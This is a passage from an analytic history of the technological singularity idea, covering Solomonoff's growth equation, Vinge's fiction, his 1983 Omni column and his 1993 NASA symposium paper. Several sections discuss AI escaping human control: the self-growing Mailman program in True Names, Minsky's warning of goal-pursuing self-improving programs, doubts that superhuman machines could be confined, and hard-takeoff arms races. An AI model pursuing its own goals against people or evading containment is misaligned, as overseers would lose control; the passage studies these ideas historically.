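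In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his estimate for the cost of a brain-equivalent machine might be 3 to 10 times too low, which at his rate of progress would delay the start by about 6 to 13 years. But he thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, because scientists can share ideas only through slow channels such as speech, while the parts of one large machine could quickly access everything in one another. Von Foerster had also attributed faster growth to communication, but between people.

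Solomonoff took the social consequences seriously. He imagined the public receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year instead of a century. But he thought intelligent machines could explain new technologies to people and predict the results of social policies much better than anyone had before. He did not claim that there was a point beyond which the future could not be predicted. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that was truly beyond human understanding. He also warned that people could bias a machine's predictions by choosing what data to give it, and that publishing a prediction could make it false.

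### What each formula assumes will not run out

The population formula requires food, space and ever faster reproduction. Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the assumption about food, and their doomsday was the point at which people would run out of space. They paid less attention to whether people would keep wanting large families. Their model assumes that cooperation improves life and that a better life leads to more people, but in the second half of the twentieth century, many people had better lives and fewer children.

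Solomonoff's loop does not have this weakness, because anyone willing to pay can turn cheaper computing into more artificial researchers, and in his calculation the annual spending never has to rise. The failure of the population forecast is therefore not direct evidence against his equation. The equation does assume an endless supply of new computing technologies and discoveries that do not get harder to make, but birth rates cannot show whether those assumptions hold.

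But the comparison is a reason to be less confident in Solomonoff's dates. The population equation fitted 24 historical estimates and stayed close to new figures for about three decades, but it still failed. Solomonoff took one trend from experience, the halving of computing costs, but he had no data showing that twice as many researchers would make costs fall twice as fast. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that Birchenall recommends the same caution for forecasts about AI, because rapid progress can be real without continuing to accelerate.

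### Evidence of influence

There is little evidence that either paper shaped the idea of the technological singularity as Vinge popularized it. His 1993 symposium paper cites neither. Solomonoff did not call his infinity point a singularity, and he cited work on AI by Lenat, Simon and his colleagues, Marvin Minsky, and himself, but nothing by von Foerster or Good. He could have known their work without citing it, but the similarity between his equation and von Foerster's doesn't show that he did, since many feedback models lead to hyperbolic growth.

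Later writers connected both papers with the singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Solomonoff's paper with those of Good and Vinge among earlier discussions of an intelligence explosion. SSC Podcast (2019) released an essay that opens with von Foerster's equation and is based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) examined the growth of human society over many millennia for a foundation concerned with the effects of AI.

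## Vinge names the singularity, 1966 to 1986

Vernor Vinge came to the singularity through writing fiction, not through a growth equation. He began with the problem of how to portray a character much more intelligent than himself. Over twenty years he turned this into a general claim about the future and gave it a name.

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. His first published story, *Apartness*, appeared in the magazine *New Worlds* in 1965.

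### The chimpanzee and the rejection letter

Vinge wrote *Bookworm, Run!* in 1962, in his last year of high school, and Campbell published it four years later in *Analog*, the renamed *Astounding*. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), an obituary on a blog, points out that cyborgs had been common in science fiction for almost four decades by then, but that writers had used them to explore stronger bodies or doubts about identity; Vinge's subject was intelligence. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, his hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory, and surgery and a wireless link to his brain have raised his intelligence to the human level. Olson, in *Singularity*, a set of reviews of Vinge's work, adds that all Norman really wants is to read.

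Vinge's first draft had a human hero, and his sister suggested a chimpanzee instead, according to the blog post *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012). The change made the story much easier to write, because an author can imagine and a reader can follow the thoughts of an animal raised to human intelligence, but not those of a human raised by the same amount.

Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the treatment. He recalled that when he tried something similar, Campbell wrote in a rejection note that Vinge couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else.

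Vinge is the only source for this exchange, and he published his recollection after he had announced the idea that it seems to foreshadow. Even if Vinge remembered it perfectly, Campbell was advising a young author on craft. He was saying that a superhuman hero would not work on the page, which is a much narrower claim than that nobody can predict a world with superhuman minds. Campbell's own stories had included such minds, but he showed them from the outside.

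Vinge found a partial way around the problem in his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969). Its title character is a misfit on a primitive planet because of her unprecedented intelligence. The setting allows her to be far more intelligent than her neighbours while readers can still understand her.

### *True Names* and Minsky's warning

Vinge returned to intelligence amplification in *True Names* (1981), a novella he wrote between June 1979 and January 1980. Fukuchi, in *ビブリオ・トーク*, a column for Japanese computer scientists, reports that the idea came from a chat on Vinge's university network. Vinge had logged in anonymously when a stranger opened a text chat with him, and each tried and failed to work out who the other was.

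In the novella, a novelist named Roger Pollack leads a second life as Mr. Slippery, one of a circle of hackers who meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real names from one another. Government agents discover his name and force him to hunt the Mailman, who has been secretly rewriting the programs that run much of the government. The Mailman always takes a day or two to answer messages, and Pollack and his fellow hacker Erythrina assume the delay means he is somewhere off the planet.

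The Mailman is a program that began about ten years earlier as a National Security Agency project. Researchers there wrote a small kernel that would run inside large computer systems, protect them, and gradually grow "in power and awareness" whatever its operators did. Managers cancelled the project, partly because they saw the resemblance to Frankenstein, but a copy survived. It is slow because it needs hours of computing to produce seconds of self-awareness. Erythrina estimates that it had only fifteen or twenty hours of human-like awareness over several years.

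If "several years" means three, the Mailman thought about 1,500 times more slowly than a person. With processors that doubled in speed every two years, a program like it would reach human speed in about 21 years. Ordinary progress by human engineers would therefore be enough to create the danger in the story, without a feedback loop. Pollack similarly reflects on the last page that processors keep getting faster and that everyone will someday own what now takes a planet's resources.

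The loop appears in one remark by Erythrina. She is old, and she has adapted the kernel to accept her personality, which she is transferring a little at a time. She tells Pollack that she will be as slow as the Mailman, "At least till I design faster processors". A mind that runs on processors and designs better ones for itself could speed up its own next improvement, but Vinge does not develop the idea further.

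Vinge also comes close to the idea of a prediction horizon. While fighting the Mailman, Pollack and Erythrina control so much computing power that their own minds grow beyond the human level. Afterwards, as an ordinary man again, Pollack almost understands for an instant "things that had once been obvious", but Vinge doesn't tell the reader what they were. The passage suggests that whether the future is intelligible depends on the observer.

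Marvin Minsky, the director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. Most of it is about his theory that people control their own minds much as Vinge's hackers control computers, through symbols that hide the machinery. But he also warned of an "ultimate risk" that people would design programs that would pursue goals and make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". He thought people would be tempted to do this partly to save themselves the effort of working out what they wanted. A slight accident of careless design would then be enough for the programs to put their own goals ahead of people's.

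Minsky's warning resembles Good's condition about docility, and Minsky was at least as prominent in artificial intelligence as Good. Yet he published it in the epilogue to a science fiction book, and all his examples came from fiction: Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, Arthur C. Clarke's HAL and Vinge's Mailman. He kept the warning and all four examples in a version of the epilogue dated 1 October 1984, which he based more closely on his "Society of Mind" theory. He did not claim that self-improvement would accelerate or that its results would be unpredictable, and he did not use the word "singularity".

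### The 1982 panel

Vinge said several times that he first used the word in 1982, on a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He told Strange Horizons, an online science fiction magazine, that the meeting was at Carnegie-Mellon University. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, from around the time of his 2011 novel *The Children of the Sky*, he named the other panellists as Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan.

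By his account in Lightspeed, Vinge told the audience that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". Earlier inventions also had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they happened. He thought it was during the talk that he noticed this was a little like a black hole, which only a few types of information can escape.

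Vinge explained the difference with Mark Twain and a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy it, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge called this an example he liked to use, so it may date from after the panel.

He gave a slightly different version to the magazine *Locus* in 2001, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He said that even a human-equivalent intelligence would very soon make things very different, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because "the creative impetus would not be from us". This matches half of Good's argument, that machines take over the inventing, but Vinge doesn't add that each machine invents a better inventor.

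All of this evidence comes from Vinge, speaking about two decades or more after the event, and in Lightspeed he said only "I think" when claiming that he first used the term there. But his accounts agree on the year and the kind of meeting, and within months of the panel he published a column making the same comparison. It is reasonable to accept that he used the word on the panel, but less reasonable to treat any particular sentence as a record of what he said.

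### The *Omni* column of January 1983

*Omni* was an American magazine that mixed popular science with science fiction. Vinge wrote about 900 words for its opinion page, "First Word". He calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website.

In the central passage, Vinge writes, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When this happens, he says, history will have reached "a kind of singularity". He compares the change to the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and expects the world to move far beyond human understanding.

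The image mixes the singularity at the centre of a black hole with the event horizon that hides it. Vinge's later remark about the few types of information that get out is more exact. In general relativity, an outside observer can still measure the mass, electric charge and spin of a settled black hole. By that comparison, people might foresee a few large facts about the world after the singularity but none of the detail. In the column, Vinge makes the stronger claim that people could not foresee even those facts.

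Vinge writes that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. If greater intelligences are coming soon and interstellar travel is a long way off, any interstellar civilization will come after the singularity, and authors can't foresee what it will be like. An author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead therefore needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

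The nuclear war also shows that Vinge did not think the singularity was inevitable. He expected it to come if technology kept advancing, but a large enough disaster could stop that progress.

Two of the four questions have clear answers: Vinge uses the word "singularity", and he claims a prediction horizon for the right reason, that the new minds will be greater than human ones. He leaves out the feedback loop in this passage. People create the greater intelligences, and his horizon requires only one generation of them, regardless of what they build next.

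On the fourth question, the column is neither fiction nor academic writing. It isn't a story, because Vinge was making a claim about the real world. It isn't academic writing, because he was addressing a magazine's general readers and gave little support for his prediction. The panel had a scholarly audience, but Vinge's contribution was a spoken remark, and he appeared alongside two other novelists.

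Vinge probably arrived at the word independently of Ulam. In the *Locus* interview he said that he looked for precursors while preparing his 1993 talk, and he mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as one of them. He thought von Neumann's idea was "not quite the same thing", because von Neumann expected technological progress itself to make the situation unknowable, while for Vinge the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". Ulam's sentence does not mention unknowability, but Vinge identified the main difference correctly.

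### When the full phrase first appeared in print

Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, says the term was "used for the very first time in its contemporary technological context" on the *Omni* page. That is a fair claim about the word "singularity" alone, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no example earlier than the column, though its editors are still asking readers for one. But the column's central passage doesn't use the full phrase "technological singularity".

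Lara and colleagues say that Vinge first used the full phrase in 1988, in the introduction to the story *The Whirligig of Time* on page 78 of his collection *Threats ... and Other Promises*.

| Date | Text or occasion | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Conference panel | "technological singularity" | Vinge's memory in 2001 |
| January 1983 | *Omni* column | "a kind of singularity", "This singularity" | The central passage |
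| 1986 | *Marooned in Realtime* | "a Singularity" | The passage that explains the idea |
| 1988 | Introduction to *The Whirligig of Time* | "technological singularity" | Page reference from Lara and colleagues |

If the reference is right, the phrase was in print by 1988, and Sandberg's date of 1993 for Vinge's coinage is too late. The phrase may have appeared in print several years earlier. By his own account, Vinge had been using it in speech for six years by then, and he had published two novels and another collection since the column.

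The idea was already changing as other people took it up. In April 1989 *Analog* published Marc Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction*, in which a character credits Vinge and explains that the Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". This explanation is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's column, because the character attributes the break to the speed of change and leaves out the superhuman mind.

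### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* ran in *Analog* from May to August 1986 and came out as a book the same year. A small group of people from the twenty-first century and later wake from suspended animation about fifty million years in the future. The continents have moved, new species have evolved, and there are no other humans. Someone then murders one of the group's leaders, and the survivors have to work out who did it and what happened to the rest of humanity.

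The characters have their own theories about the "Extinction", including war, environmental collapse and an alien attack. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis on the ideology of the idea, quotes the passage with the alternative. One character argues as follows:

1. Almost every measure of progress grew exponentially during the last two thousand years of civilization.
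2. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, and "intelligence is the basis of all progress".
3. By the middle of that century, people could probably achieve any goal that they could state objectively and without contradiction.
4. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but not ones that the survivors could understand.

The character concludes that this was "a Singularity" and that calling it an extinction is absurd. A singularity is a point past which extrapolation fails and people need new models, which here are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

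This argument is fuller than the one in the column's central passage, though it comes from a character in a detective story. Its second step comes close to describing a feedback loop, since raising intelligence is itself a kind of progress. That conclusion is easy to draw, though the character does not draw it.

The first step adds little because it doesn't explain why extrapolation should break down. A forecaster can extend an exponential curve as far as he likes. The break comes entirely from the change in intelligence. The people in this argument amplify their own intelligence, so there is no separate machine to take control of them. The date is a novelist's and not a forecast, but it is also much later than the column's "soon".

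Vinge never shows the event. The survivors spent it inside stasis fields, in which no time passes, and came out long after everyone else had gone. SF Encyclopedia says only that the novel implies a singularity, which is accurate because nobody in the group saw one. Human reasoning can solve the murder, but it can produce only a best guess about the disappearance.

This is a clever answer to Campbell's note. The author never has to write a superhuman character, and the gap in the story illustrates the claim that such characters are beyond human understanding. But the method can't test the claim, because leaving out an event as indescribable doesn't show that it can't be described.

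Vinge tried another solution in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a novel that divides the galaxy into zones with different physical laws. Superhuman intelligence is impossible in some of them, so ordinary people can have adventures there. He told Lightspeed that he made this "magical assumption" to get around the limits the singularity imposes on science fiction writers.

### A literary problem or an academic one

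Campbell's note described one author's inability to portray a superhuman mind, whereas Vinge claimed in his column that nobody could foresee a world with such minds in it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A novelist needs motives, conversations and a plot that readers can follow, but a forecaster can often manage with much less. Someone who couldn't write a line of dialogue for a superhuman mind might still predict that it would use a great deal of energy or win any contest against people. The writer's difficulty is therefore good evidence that the details would be unforeseeable, but not that everything would be.

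A friend in robotics told Vinge that the future would still be intelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who amplified their own minds could understand what came next, so the prediction horizon applies only to people who stay as they are. Pollack experiences it the same way in *True Names*.

The case for a literary origin is strong. Vinge was writing about amplified intelligence in 1962, twenty years before the panel and three years before Good's best-known paper. He remembered an editor's rejection as an early encounter with the problem, and he used the column to tell readers how it was affecting fiction. His mathematical training explains less than one might expect. He told Strange Horizons that he did not claim it gave him "any special qualification for reaching conclusions like that". The only mathematics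 in the column's central passage is the borrowed word "singularity".

Academia also contributed, though less. Vinge named the idea in front of artificial intelligence researchers, and his comparison with a black hole came from physics. He also told Lightspeed that the idea of superhuman machine intelligence went back at least to the 1950s, and that the idea that it would be beyond understanding was "probably lurking out there too". Good had come close to this second idea in 1965.

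By 1986, Vinge had linked greater-than-human intelligence to the word "singularity" and to a limit on how far ahead anyone could predict. He had developed the idea of this limit mainly through fiction and introduced the word on a panel at a scientific meeting. Looking back, he thought the term was the only thing he had said on the panel "that made a special difference".

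## Vinge's 1993 symposium paper

Ten years after his *Omni* column, Vinge developed its claim into a full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He presented the paper as one of four keynote speakers at Vision-21, a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

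In this paper Vinge uses the word "singularity", describes the feedback loop, claims that there is a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, and argues his case to an audience of scientists and engineers. None of the earlier texts, including his own, does all four.

### Four routes that depend on one trend

Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence could come about in four ways:

1. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
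2. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. It would be a good reason if the routes could fail independently. Suppose each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of success by some date. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If all four need the same thing and fail without it, the chance could be little more than 30 per cent.

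Vinge wrote that computers, networks and interfaces all depended largely on better hardware. In his 2003 annotations to the paper, published in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), he added that biology also depended on hardware, though indirectly. His forecast therefore depends much more on the hardware trend than on the number of routes to superhuman intelligence.

He cited one book for that trend, *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was also a keynote speaker at the symposium. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

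These dates are close to Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted this estimate. But Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. His dates therefore fit only the earlier part of Moravec's range. If computers did not match the brain until 2032, self-aware machines could not arrive by 2030.

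The thirty-year period given in the abstract ended in 2023, and the human era had not ended by then. The paper also gives a separate, more careful forecast, a window from 2005 to 2030. Vinge still thought this window reasonable in 2003, and in late 2026 it had about four years left.

### A runaway on a shrinking time scale

Vinge's 1983 argument required only one generation of superhuman minds. In 1993 he argued that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

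This adds a claim about timing to Good's feedback loop. A steadily shrinking time scale would suggest hyperbolic growth, but Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway", probably using "exponential" loosely to mean very fast. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, the notes for a lecture to computer systems engineers, Vinge (2005) wrote that a singularity was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite" but one where the rules profoundly change.

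Vinge gave no direct argument that the time scale would shrink. He said only that there seemed to be no reason against it, which left sceptics to supply one. They do have one, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Vinge came closer to an argument with an analogy from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test every variant in the real world. People can ask "what if" and discard bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from "the lower animals".

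The analogy explains well why thinking beats blind trial, but a simulation is limited by the knowledge that goes into it. Researchers have to test a new drug on patients because nobody can simulate a human body well enough. A faster mind would finish thinking sooner and then wait for the trial. The rise of humans was also slow by human standards, since people lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their species' history. The analogy supports a very large change better than it supports one "in the blink of an eye", as Vinge put it.

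At the closing panel, transcribed in NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), the moderator Geoffrey Landis asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that "the word design has to be weakened". He said that programmers of the largest systems were already using their tools to generate partial solutions and keeping whatever worked. The makers of an intelligent machine would do the same, and they would not fully understand the result, just as parents do not fully understand their children.

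That is a reasonable answer about the first machine, but it makes the runaway less certain. Good's argument assumes that design is an intellectual activity, so a more intelligent machine would be better at it. If progress comes partly from trying many things and keeping the best, extra intelligence helps less, and the number of trials a machine can run matters more.

### Why Vinge thought no ban would hold

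Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". His argument has three steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. A country that forbids an advance therefore only ensures that someone else gets it first.
3. So laws and customs against such machines will not stop progress towards them.

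The second step is convincing for a ban by one country but weaker for a ban by all of them, because if everyone obeys, nobody develops the technology first. Vinge has to assume that someone will cheat and that the others will be unable to stop it. The history of biological weapons partly supports him. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme. But the United States had given up its own biological weapons and did not resume making them, so competition does not always lead countries to abandon restraint.

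The argument also seems to conflict with Vinge's comment on Good that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Vinge also doubts that people could safely confine such a machine or control it with built-in rules. If he is right, the country that built one would gain no advantage over its rivals, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race.

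Vinge thought that the breakthrough would probably surprise even the researchers, who might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". This suggests how competitors could reach a point that none of them wanted to reach, since every advance before the last one rewards its owner and nobody can tell which advance will be the last. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a similar point on the panel. When the NASA scientist Carol Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business, he replied that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go".

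Vinge said that people could still set the initial conditions of the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small thing can trigger, and warned that people might not know which nudge was the right one. In 2003 he added that planning would depend on the speed of the change. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. In a "soft takeoff", it takes decades or even more than a century, which leaves time for careful experiments. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours.

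### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which differ in kind from human minds in ways he found hard to describe. He thought most speculation was about the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses about the future.

Vinge's example of a weakly superhuman mind thinks a million times faster than a person, and he guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks would give it about 38,000 years of thought. He also says that a mind that never grows would start to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. The faster mind would get through 3,000 years of thought in a little over a day of outside time.

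Vinge argued that speed is not enough. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to a human insight. The obvious answer is no. If some future mind were as far beyond the human mind as the human mind is beyond a dog's, people could not understand it however long they had.

But the comparison with dogs may not hold for people. On the panel, Moravec said that people could handle problems of almost any size if they had enough paper and sharp pencils. They are limited by time, so a machine that is like a person but faster can solve larger problems and is therefore smarter. Landis objected that discovering relativity would have been impressive even if it had taken Einstein fifty years, and Krueger replied that Einstein had still discovered it before anyone else. An audience member then complained that the panel was still talking about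 speed and not intelligence.

Vinge's prediction horizon depends on this disagreement. If Moravec is right that people lack only time and paper, a person could in principle follow any superhuman line of reasoning by working through it slowly. People would still be unable to keep up, so they could lose control of events, but the future would not be impossible to understand. A future beyond human understanding would require minds that differ in kind from human ones. The dog example shows that such differences exist between species, but not that another exists above the human level.

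Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate with one another at rates far beyond speech or writing, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He expected this to undermine the idea of a separate self, and with it the usual ideas of good and evil, which he thought belonged to a world of isolated minds that communicate slowly. These are quite specific predictions about an era he had called a "greater unknown", so like Good he did not treat the horizon as strict.

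Vinge also wrote that humans might become physically extinct, but that this might not be the scariest possibility. He expected that larger systems would still need minds of about human ability as components. The makers of these minds might give some of them a one-sided dedication that people would now regard as madness. He thought such minds might be the closest thing left to humanity.

### Amplifying people instead

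Vinge gave a large part of the paper to intelligence amplification. He thought it "very likely" that this was a much easier road to superhumanity than artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. Engineers could build on what people already are without first having to work out what that is. He did not want AI research to receive less money. He wanted people to see that ordinary work on networks and interfaces might lead to the same place, and he listed projects that deserved more attention for that reason:

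- tournaments that admit chess teams made up of a person and a computer
- interfaces that people could use away from a desk
- software to make a group of people work better than its members do alone
- the Internet as a combined tool of people and machines, which he thought might bring about the singularity before anything else did
- direct connections between computers and nerves

Some of these ideas soon became real. By 2003 Vinge had reported that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had developed matches between computer-assisted players. Mobile phones later gave billions of people network access away from a desk. But amplification has not proved to be the easier approach. By the 2020s, neural networks had advanced much further than any attempt to connect computers to brains.

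One reason, which Vinge's own figures illustrate, is that the human brain is hard to modify, even though it may contain the solutions to the hardest problems. He thought that a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims and might not require engineers to choose the target neurons precisely. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes with "exquisite precision". Adding a fast connection without giving up an existing sense would be harder still, and he suggested that it might have to grow with the brain in an embryo.

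Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a mind from scratch, but he admitted that he could not show this. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had led people to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

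### Signs that no singularity is coming

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen. He mentioned the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that human thought is not computation, and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He did not try to refute either, but reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where participants generally agreed that minds could exist without biology. He admitted that this result was easy to guess from the workshop's title, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

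Vinge also conceded more to Searle than he needed to, because Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands anything, not what it can do. A machine that understood nothing could still start a runaway by designing better machines.

Participants in the workshop disagreed about how far computers were from the power of the brain. One minority thought that the largest machines of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If that was true, or if Penrose or Searle was right, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chip design would become too complex for people to manage and too difficult to automate. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". He thought this might seem like a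 golden age, even though progress would have ended.

This test specified something to measure and a date. The speed of individual processors did stop rising quickly in the middle of that decade, close to Vinge's date, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers used more processors in parallel, and total computing power kept growing. The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, first appeared in June 1993 with a Thinking Machines computer in first place. The leader in June 2003 was about 600 times faster than that machine, and the leader in June 2013 was more than 900 times faster than the 2003 leader. Growth then slowed to a factor of about 35 over the next ten years.

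The levelling off therefore came about a decade late and was only partial. The fastest machine improved about twenty millionfold between 1993 and 2023. Computers passed the brain in about 2004 on the optimistic minority's estimate, but were still short by a factor of about 500 in 2023 on the pessimistic estimate. Vinge's sign of failure did not appear, but this does not show that a singularity is coming, since hardware could keep improving without anyone learning how to use it to build a mind.

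In 2003 Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest objection, which concerned software. Engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organize it into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-serious rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.

Under this rule, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount to software, say, one unit. If hardware doubles every two years, it improves about a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40, but software gains only ten units in the first 20 years and ten more in the next 20. Software then improves linearly, like machine intelligence in Sandberg's linear takeover. There would be no runaway, but machines could still eventually surpass people if hardware kept doubling.

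Vinge named two trends to watch: how well engineers managed large software projects, and how well they applied ideas from biology to large networks of processors working in parallel. The most important progress came from the biological side. On the 1993 panel, Moravec had already reported that the best robot vision programs were ones that learned, using an outer program that adjusted thousands of settings to maximize performance. Developers in the 2020s trained neural networks in broadly the same way, with billions of settings. This avoided the problem of writing very complex software, because nobody had to program the network's abilities line by line.

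### Vinge's later view

In 2005 Vinge told his audience at USENIX not to believe any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several scenarios instead. This advice counts against his own 1993 forecast, which he had based largely on one trend. He described four possible futures: semiconductor technology collapses, hardware levels off, the singularity arrives, or governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. He thought the singularity was the most likely of the futures that were not disasters.

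Vinge (2007) considered how the future might unfold without a singularity in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation. The foundation promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years, which Vinge said would be impractical if a singularity was coming, because what followed would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He still considered the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". The foundation's summary of the talk leaves out "non-catastrophic", which makes the claim stronger because it also ranks the singularity above every catastrophe.

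In the talk he reversed the order of events he had given in 1993, in which hardware failed first. In the new version, large software projects fail one after another, so customers stop wanting faster machines that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers then slow down, and hardware progress ends without reaching any physical limit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly computer enthusiasts in 2040 asking plaintively where the singularity was.

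He then sketched three possible histories that could follow. In "A Return to MADness", countries under environmental stress go back to threatening one another with nuclear weapons and eventually use them. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, which Vinge feared was much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended research into extending life, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would plan that far ahead. He also recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would require the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold. At the 1993 panel, Landis had asked the speakers which technological advance they would wish for, and Vinge had chosen cheap transport to orbit.

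The 2007 version is a weaker test than the one from 1993. Vinge listed symptoms such as spectacular failures in large automation projects, but some large projects fail in every decade, and he did not say how many failures would be enough. He offered the only date, 2040, as a joke.

He also sounded less afraid of extinction. According to the foundation's summary, he thought intelligent machines would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because human minds can work without being connected to everything else. When someone asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to spare it, Vinge said, "About four hours."

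### The paper as scholarship

The call for papers, Schilling (1992), *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium*, says that the event "fosters speculative concepts". Poster presenters had to submit a one-page abstract for assessment, and the organizers promised to publish selected papers. The organizers invited Vinge, so he did not go through this process. Neither the call nor the foreword to the proceedings mentions referees for the invited papers. Marc Millis, a NASA engineer on the organizing committee, wrote in the proceedings that new visions needed "a less rigorous environment" while they developed. Vinge refers to "informal reviewers" and thanks a colleague at San Diego State University and an employee of Sun Microsystems for discussing his draft.

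The paper was an invited lecture that a government research agency printed, and there is no sign of formal peer review. It is still academic writing in the sense that it addresses an argument to scholars. The attendee list names about 75 people, nearly half of them from NASA Lewis. In the notes on Vinge's discussion session, participants talk about how sculptors use computers and who should have access to the Internet, and nobody challenges his forecast.

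The organizers chose Vinge as a keynote speaker partly because of his fiction. According to the foreword, they picked keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. The foreword introduces Vinge as a mathematician, a computer scientist and a well-known science fiction writer. The call for papers names two of his works, both fiction, *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

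Fiction also makes up nine of the paper's thirty numbered sources. Five others are journal articles, two are private communications, and one is Vinge's *Omni* column. In another entry, Vinge asks for help finding a "Meta-Golden Rule" he remembered Good proposing, which was to treat one's inferiors as one would like to be treated by one's superiors. Most of the remaining twelve are books.

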